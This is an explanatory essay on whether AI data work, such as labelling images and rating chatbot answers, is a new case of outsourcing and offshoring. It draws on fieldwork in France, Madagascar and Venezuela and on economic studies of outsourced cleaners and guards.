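# AI data work as a case of outsourcing and offshoring: the similarity argument

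## What AI data work is and what the similarity argument claims

AI data work is paid human work that produces, labels, rates or checks data for building and running AI systems. Some workers outline pedestrians in street scenes, while others write sample answers to legal questions or mark the better of two chatbot replies. Most work for contractors or online platforms rather than for the companies whose products they improve. The similarity argument, held by a number of researchers, is that this work is a recent case of the outsourcing and offshoring that earlier changed clothing, electronics, data entry and call centres. The argument is of practical interest because those who accept it can draw on decades of experience with those industries when deciding who should answer for working conditions.

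### One task, from the developer to the worker and back

A common task is to compare several answers from a chatbot. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes how contractors do this for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several ChatGPT replies. Hundreds of contractors read prompts for this work. Altogether, OpenAI has thousands of contractors working on its models, according to *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026).

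The chain between Google and its data workers is better known. Google buys ratings from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, and GlobalLogic hires the raters, most of them in the United States. One rater described the job to Varsha Bansal of the Guardian, in an article reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025). The rater receives a prompt with two sample responses, chooses the one that better fits the guidelines, and marks any violations. Other raters then judge the same case, and if the raters disagree, they meet to settle on an answer. She said she had no idea where the ratings went.

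The fullest published account of how data workers' output is used to train a model is an older paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-work company. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each recording one human preference.

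From these pairs the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores have to predict which of two answers, A or B, a person would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the common way to represent such choices. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that a labeller will prefer A about 73% of the time. In the last step, the researchers had the chatbot answer about 31,000 prompts without human labels and adjusted it to favour answers that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

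The labour had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. One round of rankings is not enough, however. According to Meta's report on its own chatbot, *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chatbot changes, so Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning. A developer that works this way has to keep buying comparisons, in amounts that rise and fall with its training schedule.

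Google disputes that its raters help train its models. It told the Guardian that ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, raters who choose between two answers for Google are only testing its product, even though the same task is used for training at another company.

### What counts as AI data work

*Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) divides data work by its use into preparation, verification and impersonation. In preparation, people produce training data, for example by recording their voices, transcribing the recordings, and labeling the speaker's tone or age. In verification, they check outputs, for instance whether a search engine's results match the query. In impersonation, they do by hand some or all of what a company presents as automated. OpenAI's rankings belong to preparation,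 while Google's raters, as Google describes them, would be verifiers.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether workers are impersonating an AI system. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* cites press coverage of hundreds of workers in India who kept the checkout running at Amazon Go stores, where customers appeared to pay automatically. Amazon rejected that account and said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the system, though the same person may well do both kinds of work.

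In *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues exclude software developers, machine learning engineers, and social media content moderators whose decisions do not feed into AI production. They include in their definition that companies often outsource the work to low-paid and marginalised people. It seems better to leave that out, because it comes close to assuming what the similarity argument has to show and fits some of the newer work badly. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors for the company Mercor who write scoring guides, or "rubrics", for teaching models and grading their answers, and who call the pay excellent.

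### Outsourcing and offshoring

Outsourcing is paying an outside supplier, in any country, for work the firm's own employees could have done. Offshoring is having work done in another country, whether by a contractor or by the firm's own branch. A company can do either without the other. The table gives an AI example and an older one for each combination. "Home" means the country of the lead firm, which is the company that sells the final product and sets the terms for its suppliers.

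| | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the firm** | AI: Tesla's own staff in Buffalo, New York, label driving footage. Older: Levi Strauss sewed jeans in its own US plants until the early 2000s. | AI: Amazon's own staff in Bucharest reviewed recordings from the Alexa voice assistant. Older: American Airlines ran a data-entry subsidiary in Barbados. |
| **Outside the firm** | AI: GlobalLogic's US raters judge answers from Google's Gemini. Older: New York sewing contractors worked for clothing manufacturers in the same city. | AI: Sama's centres in Kenya and Uganda label images for client companies. Older: Foxconn assembles iPhones in China for Apple. |

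Vendors, the companies that sell data work to a lead firm, come in two main forms. A business process outsourcing (BPO) company, such as Sama, employs staff, usually in offices, to do service work for clients. A crowdwork platform gives out tasks online to people it treats as independent contractors, as Amazon's Mechanical Turk has done since 2005. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that companies, call centres and start-ups recruit some of the workers in Egypt, but most find tasks on global platforms. Large developers use both forms. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026) counted at least 30 vendors supplying Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The true number is probably higher, because the count relies on public information and the companies seldom name their suppliers.

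Real arrangements do not always fit the table. Microsoft runs its own crowdwork platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, where only its staff and authorised partners can post tasks. Muldoon and colleagues class such platforms as internal. But the workers come through outside vendors and are not Microsoft employees, so by the definition above Microsoft has outsourced the labour and kept the software. Where a vendor is based is also not a reliable sign of whether work is offshored. Of the 30 companies on Silva's list, 20 are headquartered in the United States, and many of those recruit worldwide.

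### The earlier waves

Clothing firms were early to separate design from sewing. In the early twentieth century, manufacturers in New York gave cut cloth to small competing workshops to sew. From the 1960s, brands and retailers in the United States and Western Europe placed more of their orders in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, and later in China and Bangladesh. The collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh in 2013 killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom sewed clothes for Western brands that did not employ them.

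Electronics companies first moved production abroad through their own branches. Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in the early 1960s. Later, many brands stopped manufacturing and hired contractors such as Foxconn. Economists call the result a global value chain, a series of stages across firms and countries that turns inputs into a final product. Electronics also has the best-known cases of upgrading, in which a supplier moves into better-paid or more skilled stages. Taiwanese and South Korean firms went from simple assembly to making some of the world's most advanced chips.

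Data entry was among the first office jobs to move offshore. In 1983 American Airlines moved the work of typing in data from used tickets from Oklahoma to Barbados. Its planes flew the tickets there, and the data came back by satellite. The work itself is perhaps the closest predecessor of data labelling, since both consist of short, repetitive tasks that a computer can count.

Call centres and other back-office services spread on a much larger scale in the 1990s and 2000s, when, according to Muldoon and colleagues, the internet made communication cheaper. General Electric ran such services from its own unit in India and later sold most of the unit, which became the outsourcing company Genpact. Some vendors from this period now sell AI data work. Tubaro and colleagues found that companies in Madagascar and Egypt that had long provided services such as call centres had added data work to their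 offer. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) likewise describes African data-work operations as mainly offshore centres for North American and European companies. At least part of the AI supply chain therefore uses the same firms and trade routes as earlier outsourcing.

### The argument and how much it claims

Tubaro and colleagues, whose study of France, Madagascar and Venezuela makes the fullest case for similarity, call the AI supply chain an instance of outsourcing and offshoring trends familiar from other globalised industries. Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, names textiles, electronics and data entry among the precedents. Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

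1. AI labour chains share certain features with older chains. A lead firm buys work from competing vendors, sets the standards they must meet, and can have the work done where wages are lower.
2. In the older chains, those features caused low pay, insecure jobs and weak bargaining power.
3. Nothing about AI stops the same features from having the same effects.
4. So the same explanation applies to AI, and largely the same remedies.

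Without the third premise, the first two show only that AI workers are at risk. Scholars also disagree about the second premise. Some analysts of global value chains explain offshoring by efficiency and expect poorer countries to move into higher-value work over time. Others, including the economists William Milberg and Deborah Winkler, argue that lead firms deliberately keep their suppliers competing with one another, which keeps those suppliers from advancing. Tubaro and colleagues side with the critics, but a reader who takes the hopeful view of clothing and electronics could accept every similarity they point to and still expect AI data work to turn out well. The case for remedies also depends on those remedies having worked in the older industries. Tubaro and colleagues single out due diligence law, which requires a company to look for and deal with abuses throughout its supply chain,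 not only among its own staff.

People who say that AI data work is "like" earlier outsourcing may be making stronger or weaker claims. The weakest is that the two resemble each other. Descriptions of who employs the workers, where they live and on what terms they work are enough to support this claim, which would be false if most data workers were well-paid staff of the developers. The evidence so far supports it, though more clearly for outsourcing than for offshoring. The Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States found a median wage of $15 an hour, and the survey report rejects the idea that low-wage work goes abroad while high-wage work flourishes at home. A survey of that size cannot show how typical such pay is, but it does show that developers can find cheap labour without going abroad.

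A stronger claim is that the same mechanisms are at work. Descriptions of conditions can't establish this, because two industries can have low pay for different reasons. The useful evidence comes from comparisons that keep the task the same and vary the supposed cause. Silva reports one such comparison from Fairwork, an Oxford and Berlin research project, which found that crowdworkers in poorer countries face substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they do the same tasks for the same client and perform as well or better. This is what one would expect if location and bargaining power set the terms, and it is hard to explain by productivity. Comparing a developer's own employees with outside workers on the same task would test the effect of outsourcing in the same way. If the employees fared just as badly, something other than outsourcing would have to explain the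 conditions.

The strongest claim is that the comparison leaves out nothing important. One counterexample would refute it, provided that the new feature changes outcomes or remedies and not just technique. One possible counterexample is that labelled data can help automate labelling itself. Supporting the claim is much harder, because it requires checking each possible counterexample. Tubaro and colleagues do not make this claim. They emphasise continuity but concede that digital platforms have transformed outsourcing and offshoring in every setting they studied.

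### The rival view

The rival view is that platforms and machine learning have created a new kind of labour relation, and that the older industries are a poor guide to it. A clothing brand places its order with a factory that has an address, a manager and a payroll, whereas a client on a crowdwork platform posts an open call and may never know who answered it. Software does much of the manager's job, and the client can refuse to pay for work it judges poor. The product also differs, because the worker's answers go into a system meant to do such tasks automatically.

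The best-known case for novelty is *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, whose subtitle refers to "a new global underclass". Muldoon and colleagues summarise it as a book about people whom opaque employment practices and software systems hide from view. But Gray and Suri do not treat the work as entirely new, since they trace it back to nineteenth-century piecework. Lilly Irani, a scholar of computing and culture, had argued earlier that Mechanical Turk lets programmers call on people as if they were part of the computer. The sociologists Antonio Casilli and Julian Posada made the case more generally in 2019, defining a platform as a hybrid of market and firm that puts its users to work through software, breaks their labour into tasks that generate data, and aims for automation. Casilli also co-wrote the main paper arguing for similarity,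 which keeps most of that definition, so the two camps overlap in both people and ideas.

The similarity argument and its rival differ most clearly on the worker's legal status. Tubaro recalls that scholars and policymakers first treated data work as a branch of "uberised" labour, like driving or delivering food through an app. They saw the main wrong as misclassification, in which platforms classify people as independent contractors when they ought to count as employees. Reclassification would give crowdworkers rights they now lack, but it would do nothing for a labeller in Antananarivo who already has an employment contract with a small local firm that depends on orders from France. Defenders of the similarity argument base much of their case on workers like this labeller. The rival view is more persuasive for someone who works alone on a platform and is linked to the client only by a single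 task, which sociologists call an arm's-length tie. The firm in Antananarivo is more likely to have an embedded tie with its client, a lasting relationship that involves trust and shared information.

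## The three-country study that makes the case for similarity

Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli, Maxime Cornet, Clément Le Ludec and Juana Torres Cierpe studied data workers in France, Venezuela and Madagascar, including workers like the labeller in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital. The three groups work on very different terms, but the researchers concluded that all three are at a disadvantage for the same reason: the companies that profit from AI keep them outside their own workforce. If this is right, a worker's legal status matters less than earlier research assumed.

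### How the researchers gathered their evidence

The project began in France in 2018, because most existing research covered English-speaking countries. The team soon learned that French technology companies also bought data work from former colonies, so in 2020 it extended the fieldwork to Madagascar. In the same period it surveyed Spain and Spanish-speaking Latin America, with Venezuela as the main case.

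| Setting | Questionnaires | Interviews | Main source of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 908 | 92, with workers, technology companies and vendors | One French platform |
| Madagascar | 294 | 215, of which 180 with workers | Data-work companies |
| Spain and Latin America | 2,428 | 58, all with workers | Two international platforms |
| Egypt (for comparison) | None | Managers of three companies | Offices in Cairo |

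The Venezuelan case is smaller than it appears in the table. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024) report 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers posted the Latin American questionnaires as paid tasks on the platforms, so they reached only people already active there and willing to take such a task. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) write in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* that nobody knows the make-up of a platform's workforce, so it makes little sense to call any sample representative.

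In Madagascar the team worked mostly in person and observed four companies. The methods differ a good deal between countries, and Tubaro and colleagues accept that this rules out a strict comparison. They use each country to show how one arrangement works.

### Two ideas borrowed from sociology

The sociologists Donald Tomaskovic-Devey and Dustin Avent-Holt developed relational inequality theory, which explains pay partly by who can make claims on an organisation's resources. An engineer at a profitable AI company can ask for a share of the profits, but a labeller at an outside vendor has no standing to ask, despite adding to those profits. According to the theory, outsourcing should therefore lower pay even when skill and experience are equal. Economists have looked for this effect among cleaners and security guards.

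The other idea, embeddedness, concerns the choice between arm's-length ties, which let a buyer raise or cut its orders quickly, and embedded ties, which help when both sides have to solve problems together. The sociologist Brian Uzzi developed the theory by studying dressmaking firms in New York, so it comes from one of the older industries. Tubaro and colleagues apply it to workers, who can have vertical ties to an employer and horizontal ties to one another.

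From this they predicted that companies would buy data preparation at arm's length, since volume matters more than trust in that work. They expected companies to prefer embedded ties for verification and impersonation, which involve higher standards, confidential information or both.

### France: working from home, mostly for extra money

Most of the French participants used a platform that accepts only French residents and has mainly French clients. It started as a French version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk and later began to manage projects for clients. Its workers recorded their voices, tagged objects in pictures and removed personal details from CVs. Slightly over two-thirds had another job. Few did data tasks full time, because the pay was too low and irregular to live on in France. Casilli and colleagues add that most were women, often with children, and that more than one in five lived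 below the poverty line.

Many participants also had no contact with clients or other workers, and most were unwilling to put time into learning the work better, let alone into organising. The work in France was outsourced with little or no offshoring, so these conditions can arise without moving work to a poorer country.

Some French participants worked for international platforms. One of them checked whether an American technology company's voice assistant had correctly understood its users. Five organisations were involved, none of them French. The American company obtained the work through a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and used a Spanish subcontractor for recruitment. A contractor in Italy managed the work from day to day.

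Tubaro and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "deep labour", after the layered networks used in deep learning. Workers in such chains receive training and supervision but no employment contract. The chains also make it hard for workers to know whom to approach about pay or a technical fault.

### Madagascar: office jobs at the far end of a French chain

Home internet is expensive in Madagascar, so platforms play a smaller part there. Small and medium-sized companies hire staff, provide computers and office space, and take on large orders, mainly from France. In Paris, members of the team interviewed 30 founders and employees at 22 AI companies and reported in The Conversation that most of the data work went to Malagasy contractors.

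Besides having a background in call centres, some of these companies benefit from tax-free zones that the government created for the textile industry in 1989, which is another link to earlier outsourcing. Of the 48 digital-services businesses in the zones, 26 were French-owned and only nine were Malagasy-owned.

The staff were young and well educated, and many saw the job as a first step after university. Most earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. According to Casilli and colleagues, about half of that was a performance bonus, a practice they compare to older ways of paying manufacturing workers.

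The group's publications differ on how secure the jobs were. In The Conversation, its members describe workers in formal companies as generally permanent, but Tubaro and colleagues report that contracts were often short because foreign demand fluctuated. They also found that late payment was common and that wages lagged behind inflation. Even so, these workers had steadier incomes than platform workers, and they had colleagues to learn from.

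Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023), in *The problem with annotation*, traced two French products back to the people who labelled their data. They interviewed 26 data workers and eight employees of French start-ups, and used pseudonyms for the companies. A start-up provided some of the funding, which the researchers used to pay interviewees and gain access to its workforce.

One product was a canteen checkout that recognises the dishes on a tray. Labellers in Antananarivo outlined and named the food in photographs, and some specialised in starters or main courses. When they were unsure, they asked a team leader, who could pass the question on to Paris through an online chat. The start-up then revised its instructions, for example when a canteen introduced new dishes. Its managers had looked at Mechanical Turk but decided the quality was too poor. The chief executive preferred people he called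 "almost-employees". This is an embedded tie because the start-up gets much of the control and continuity it would have with its own staff, while the workers remain on someone else's payroll.

The other product was a "smart" security system for shops. Its maker advertised software that spots shoplifting on existing cameras and alerts the staff. Annotators in Madagascar told the researchers that they received six-to-eight-second clips almost as soon as the cameras recorded them. They had less than a minute to decide whether the customer was stealing, and worked shifts that covered nights and weekends. If they marked a clip as theft or suspicious, someone in the shop got an alert. A French supermarket manager reported an alert every thirty seconds on the ground floor and asked the company to stop flagging shopping bags.

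This is impersonation, as Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) describe it in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*. Le Ludec and colleagues suspect that the software only detected human figures and left the judgement to the annotators. But the annotators also labelled stored videos and checked one another's labels, so the company may have been automating part of the task. If so, the impersonation both let the company sell an unfinished product and supplied data for finishing it.

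The Malagasy evidence supports only part of the prediction about tasks and ties. As expected, verification took place only in formal companies. But impersonation also occurred in informal ones, some of which consisted of a well-rated platform worker handing out tasks to relatives and friends. A client probably could not rely on such a group's discretion, and may not even know the group exists.

The three companies the researchers visited in Egypt resembled the Malagasy ones and served clients in China and the Gulf. One owner described an office in suburban Cairo where staff checked feeds from Chinese face-recognition cameras. The researchers could not find out whether this was another case of impersonation.

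### Venezuela: platform work for dollars

Venezuela had no tradition of selling computing services abroad. After its economy collapsed in the mid-2010s, many educated people turned to international platforms because these paid in dollars, while the local currency lost value almost daily. In the Latin American survey, almost two-thirds of Venezuelan respondents had a university degree, and platform work was the main source of income for three-quarters. They earned an average of $70 a month from it, compared with an average local wage of $138, though the figures are not directly comparable because platform earnings depend on how many tasks a person can get.

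Many of the tasks were among the lowest paid on the market. Solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, usually paid $0.50 to $1.50. A set of selfies for a face-recognition dataset paid $3 to $5, but workers worried about what else might happen to the pictures. Old computers, slow connections and power cuts kept them from doing many better tasks. They had to go through online payment companies, individual brokers or the black market to turn their earnings into money they could spend, with fees and risks at each stage.

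One platform limited Venezuelans to 10% of the tasks in its international projects because it wanted a more varied group of workers and considered Venezuelans' work unsatisfactory. Slower workers then often found that a project had run out of tasks before they could submit anything. Other workers wrote scripts to get around the quota. Tubaro and colleagues blame the quality problems on unreliable electricity and outdated equipment. This seems plausible, but they had no measurements of quality to test it. The quota was temporary, and they saw no similar one elsewhere in Latin America.

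Unlike the French workers, Venezuelans relied heavily on one another. Equal Times' *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere* reports, from the same research programme, that 41% of Venezuelans had heard of the work from someone they knew, compared with 18% across Latin America. They shared advice and tricks in online groups, which Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025), in *Uninvited Protagonists*, treat as a form of collective agency. In the study's terms, they had strong horizontal ties and almost no vertical ones.

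Some Venezuelan data work was less detached from the platforms, however. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro examine a scheme that offered Venezuelans training and a minimum hourly wage. Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, ran it from March 2020 to April 2021. A single platform can evidently move its workers partway towards employment and back again within about a year.

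### Two axes and one explanation

Tubaro and colleagues place their cases along two axes: distance from the countries where AI companies are based, and embeddedness.

| | Arm's length | Embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | France | No main case |
| **Distant** | Venezuela | Madagascar |

Nearby workers can get better-paid tasks and fall back on other jobs. Embedded workers have steadier pay and more security. Workers in Venezuela have neither advantage, and the researchers found that the power gap between workers and clients was widest there.

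The axes describe how bad the disadvantage is, and Tubaro and colleagues return to relational inequality to explain why it exists. The Malagasy workers were employees but were still poorly paid, because their contract was with a small local company under pressure from its competitors, while the client held the wealth. Their case doesn't fit the explanation in earlier research, which had blamed the lack of an employment relationship. The researchers conclude that exclusion from the lead firm's resources harms all data workers, whatever their legal status, so they want remedies that go beyond reclassification.

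The meaning of "distance" is not entirely clear. Tubaro and colleagues treat geography as a stand-in for closeness in institutions, culture and language. Yet they chose Madagascar partly because it is close to France in these respects. French is spoken by 26% of the population, and Tubaro notes that the two countries also have legal and institutional ties. The main thing the Malagasy and Venezuelan workers share is a lack of good jobs at home. If the axis measures that lack, a worker in a depressed region of a rich country could count as distant too.

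### Does the conclusion follow?

The Malagasy case shows that an employment contract isn't enough to secure good conditions. But Malagasy staff had steadier pay than platform workers, and those in formal companies did better than those in informal ones, so status still mattered. "Whatever their status" is best taken to mean that no status the researchers observed removed the disadvantage.

Exclusion from the lead firm is harder to establish as the cause. Everyone in the three main cases worked outside the lead firm, and the researchers did not compare them with people doing the same tasks on an AI company's own payroll. They acknowledge that case studies are not well suited to testing causes. The study also lacks workers at a vendor in the client's own country, which is the empty cell in the table. Including such workers, for example GlobalLogic's raters in the United States, would help separate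 the effect of having a stable employer from that of living in a poor country.

Local wages are an alternative explanation. Tubaro and colleagues found that Malagasy data workers earned about as much as others in the local outsourcing sector. A later survey, *Data Work in Egypt*, by Tubaro, Casilli and two co-authors, similarly puts average platform earnings at $1.22 an hour, slightly above the national average of $1.01. Le Ludec and colleagues estimate that Malagasy annotation companies paid from $0.41 an hour for basic workers to $1.70 for managers, and contrast this with an average of $3.13 on Mechanical Turk. Three-quarters of Mechanical Turk workers live in the United States, so the gap probably has more to do with where workers live than with whether they are employees or freelancers.

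The two explanations can be combined. Outsourcing lets an AI company pay as little as workers in the vendor's labour market will accept, instead of what its own staff expect, and the local economy determines how low that is. This would also explain why some contractors at Mercor describe their pay as excellent, since they too work outside the lead firm but have scarce skills. Working outside the lead firm seems to lead to low pay mainly where many other people could do the work and have few better options.

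The comparison with older industries has a similar weakness. Tubaro and colleagues write that the AI supply chain mirrors those of textiles and consumer electronics, but they collected no data on either. They rely on theories built from those industries and on their knowledge of local outsourcing. When a theory is general enough to fit dressmaking, electronics and data work, it is fairly easy to find similarities between them. A direct test would compare pay, contract length and promotion among annotators, call-centre agents and garment workers in the same city, matched by education.

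The case for similarity is much stronger for call centres than for clothing. In Madagascar, the same companies sell both call-centre services and data work to clients in the same country, and pay similar wages for both. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* covers companies that operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, which gives some reason to think this pattern extends beyond Madagascar. Venezuela fits less well because it had hardly any outsourcing industry to build on, and platforms let its workers enter the trade individually, without a local company, a tax-free zone or an office.

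### What has changed since the fieldwork

The fieldwork for the main study ended in 2022, before the boom in chatbot training. The workers' typical tasks were labelling images, recording speech and solving captchas. According to Rest of World, Venezuelans made up as much as 75% of the workforce at companies such as Mighty AI and Scale AI in 2018, but workers and researchers told the magazine that these jobs had become scarce and poorly paid with the rise of generative AI. This fits the picture of weak, easily replaced suppliers, but it also means that the Venezuelan case describes a market that has partly disappeared.

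Newer research covers rating chatbot answers, a kind of work that has grown. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026) reports on a study of 35 Europeans who do this work on Outlier, another Scale AI platform. The study comes from the organisation Reversing.Works and DiPLab, the research programme behind the three-country study. These workers appear to be in the same position as the French ones, near the clients but at arm's length. That suggests the categories still apply, though a study of 35 people cannot show how common the arrangement is.

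Julian Posada has interviewed 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan. In *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, Posada (2026) argues that AI depends on existing inequalities within and between countries, a conclusion close to that of Tubaro and colleagues. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada also thinks that gig-style terms are spreading to doctors and lawyers. These professionals would be a useful test of the exclusion theory, because they have the skills and alternatives that most Venezuelan workers lacked.

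### What the authors concede about platforms

Tubaro and colleagues concede that platforms have transformed outsourcing, and they explain the change using Casilli and Posada's definition of a platform. Their fieldwork led them to revise one of its four criteria, that a platform is a hybrid of market and firm. They now say a platform can be a market, a firm or anything in between. They keep the other three criteria, which concern software, small tasks that generate data, and automation. By this standard, even a Malagasy company with an office and a payroll is a platform. The revised criterion excludes little, so the other three have to distinguish data work from earlier outsourcing.

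Software and small tasks do this only in part, as the earlier data-entry work in Barbados shows. Automation is a clearer difference, because an ordinary call centre of the 1990s answered customers' questions without producing material to train a machine to answer them. Tubaro gives content moderation as an example of an older service that AI has changed in this way. Algorithms now do some of the moderation, and moderators also train, check and correct them.

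## Moving the work outside the firm

Tubaro and colleagues attribute data workers' poor terms to their exclusion from the lead firm, but everyone in their main cases was already outside it. Economists who study cleaners and security guards have had better evidence, because they can compare people who do the same job inside and outside a firm and can follow some of them as they move between the two. Their results support the exclusion theory and give a rough idea of how much pay exclusion could account for.

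### Why firms buy work they could do themselves

The British economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if markets are a good way to organise production. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find suppliers, agree on a price, write a contract and check what arrives. Employing people avoids much of this, because a manager can tell them what to do. But management gets harder as a firm grows. According to Coase, a firm keeps taking on activities until organising one more would cost as much as buying it.

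Put as a formula, a firm should buy a piece of work when

P + T < W + M

P is the supplier's price, and T is the cost of finding, instructing and checking the supplier. W is what the firm would pay its own employees for the work, and M is the cost of managing them, including their idle time.

For much data work, M is high and T is low. A developer that needs comparisons before each round of training would have idle labellers between rounds if it employed them itself, while a vendor can move them to another client's project. Sending the files costs almost nothing, and the developer can check quality by including items whose answers it already knows. T rises when the instructions are hard to write down or the data are secret.

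David Weil, an American economist who later ran the US Labor Department's wage-enforcement division, argued in *The Fissured Workplace* (2014) that investors pressed large companies to concentrate on a few core activities, such as design and branding, and to hand the rest to contractors and franchisees. The companies kept control of how the work was done. A hotel chain may employ none of the people who clean its rooms and still specify how they make the beds, send inspectors, and drop an operator that falls short. AI developers do something similar when they keep model design in-house and write the guidelines that a vendor's raters must follow.

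Outsourcing saves money partly because large firms tend to pay even their least skilled staff above the market rate. Coworkers compare their pay, and large gaps cause trouble. *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2016) opens with a passage in which Weil suggests that an employer could avoid this problem by changing the firm's boundaries. Once the cleaners work for a contractor, their wages are part of the contractor's price, and the company can choose the lowest bid.

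Both accounts can be true of the same firm, but they imply different effects on pay. If a firm outsources only to save on management and idle time, workers who do the same job for a contractor should earn about the same as before. If Weil is right, they should earn less, and the drop should be largest where the firm used to pay best.

### What outsourcing did to the pay of cleaners and guards

Dube and Kaplan (2010), in *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations*, used a large US household survey covering 1983 to 2000. They chose janitors and security guards because the survey's codes show whether these workers are employed by a contractor. For example, a janitor employed in the building-services industry works for a contractor, while one employed by a bank works in-house.

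Outsourced janitors earned 14% less than in-house ones, and outsourced guards 21% less. After Dube and Kaplan adjusted for age, education, union membership, location and other characteristics, the gap was between 4% and 5% for janitors and close to 20% for guards. The survey interviewed many people twice, a year apart, so Dube and Kaplan could also look at workers who moved between in-house and contract jobs in the same occupation. Among these workers, the gap was about 7% for janitors and 11% for guards. This comparison is useful because a person's skill is unlikely to change much in a year.

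Across all their methods, Dube and Kaplan found a wage penalty of 4–7% for outsourced janitors and 8–24% for outsourced guards. Outsourced janitors were also less likely to have health insurance through their employer: 24% did, against 49% of in-house janitors. Dube and Kaplan also checked whether contractors paid everyone badly, and found no comparable penalty for clerical staff at the same contractors, who were not outsourced.

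The German evidence is stronger because Goldschmidt and Schmieder could track whole groups of jobs as they changed employer. They searched social security records for nearly all private-sector employees from 1975 to 2009, looking for cases where at least ten people left a large workplace together and turned up the next year at a company that provided catering, cleaning, security or logistics. Daimler, for example, put several of its canteens into a separate company in 2005, and most of the staff stayed where they were. They found about 1,000 such cases.

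Goldschmidt and Schmieder matched each outsourced worker with a similar one in the same industry and occupation whose job stayed in-house. Before the outsourcing, the two groups' wages moved together. Within three years, the outsourced workers were earning about 10% less than the others, and the gap remained after ten years. Outright pay cuts were small, and most of the gap opened because the outsourced workers stopped getting rises. They worked as many days a year as before, so fewer days of work can't explain the loss.

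The economists then estimated how much each workplace paid above or below the norm for similar people. The outsourced workers' new employers paid a premium about 10% lower than the old ones, which accounts for the whole wage loss. Workers who left better-paying employers tended to lose more. These results are what Weil's account would predict. They also come close to directly testing relational inequality theory, because the workers lost their claim on a prosperous firm while the job stayed the same.

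Subcontractors can compete on more than pay. *Cutting Hours Through Outsourcing* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, finds that they win contracts partly by cutting hours and jobs at the client's site. The remaining staff then work harder, and the client or its customers accept lower quality. A data vendor that bids for a project by promising more labels per hour would be making the same kind of offer.

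The main studies behind the similarity argument contain no comparable estimate for data work. A study closest to the German design would follow labellers whom a developer moved to a vendor. There may be few such cases, because many developers bought this work from the start and had no in-house jobs to move.

It is also unclear how well the older estimates apply to AI data work. A wage penalty of 4–24% is small compared with pay differences between countries, so outsourcing without offshoring would explain only a modest part of a Madagascan labeller's low pay. But leading AI companies pay their own staff far more than a German factory does. If losses grow with the firm's pay premium, as they did in Germany, the penalty could be much larger. Goldschmidt and Schmieder also warn that the effect may be quite different outside low-skilled services, so their estimates may not apply to lawyers and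 doctors who train chatbots.

### Five forms of supply chain

A firm that moves data work outside can give it to anyone from a stranger on Mechanical Turk to a contractor that does nothing else. In *The Governance of Global Value Chains* (2005), Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon classified the relationships between buyers and suppliers, and their classification became the standard scheme for clothing, electronics and food. They argued that the form of the relationship depends on how complex the information is that buyer and supplier must exchange, how easily they can put it into written instructions, and how capable the available suppliers are.

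| Form | Complex information | Easy to write down | Capable suppliers | Nearest case in data work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No | Yes | Yes | Open crowdwork |
| Modular | Yes | Yes | Yes | Managed platforms |
| Relational | Yes | No | Yes | BPO companies in close contact with a client |
| Captive | Yes | Yes | No | Small BPO companies that rely on one client's tools and training |
| Hierarchy | Yes | No | No | The developer's own labelling staff |

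The lead firm's control increases from the top of the table to the bottom. In a market, either side can easily end the relationship. In a hierarchy, the firm does the work itself, and its managers direct it.

Open crowdwork counts as a market because the tasks are simple, the instructions fit on a screen, and the client needs no lasting contact with anyone. It is an unusual market, though, because Gereffi and colleagues assumed that buyers and sellers in a market have roughly equal power, while a client on Mechanical Turk can reject finished work without paying for it. The client's power comes from the platform's rules, which the three variables don't cover.

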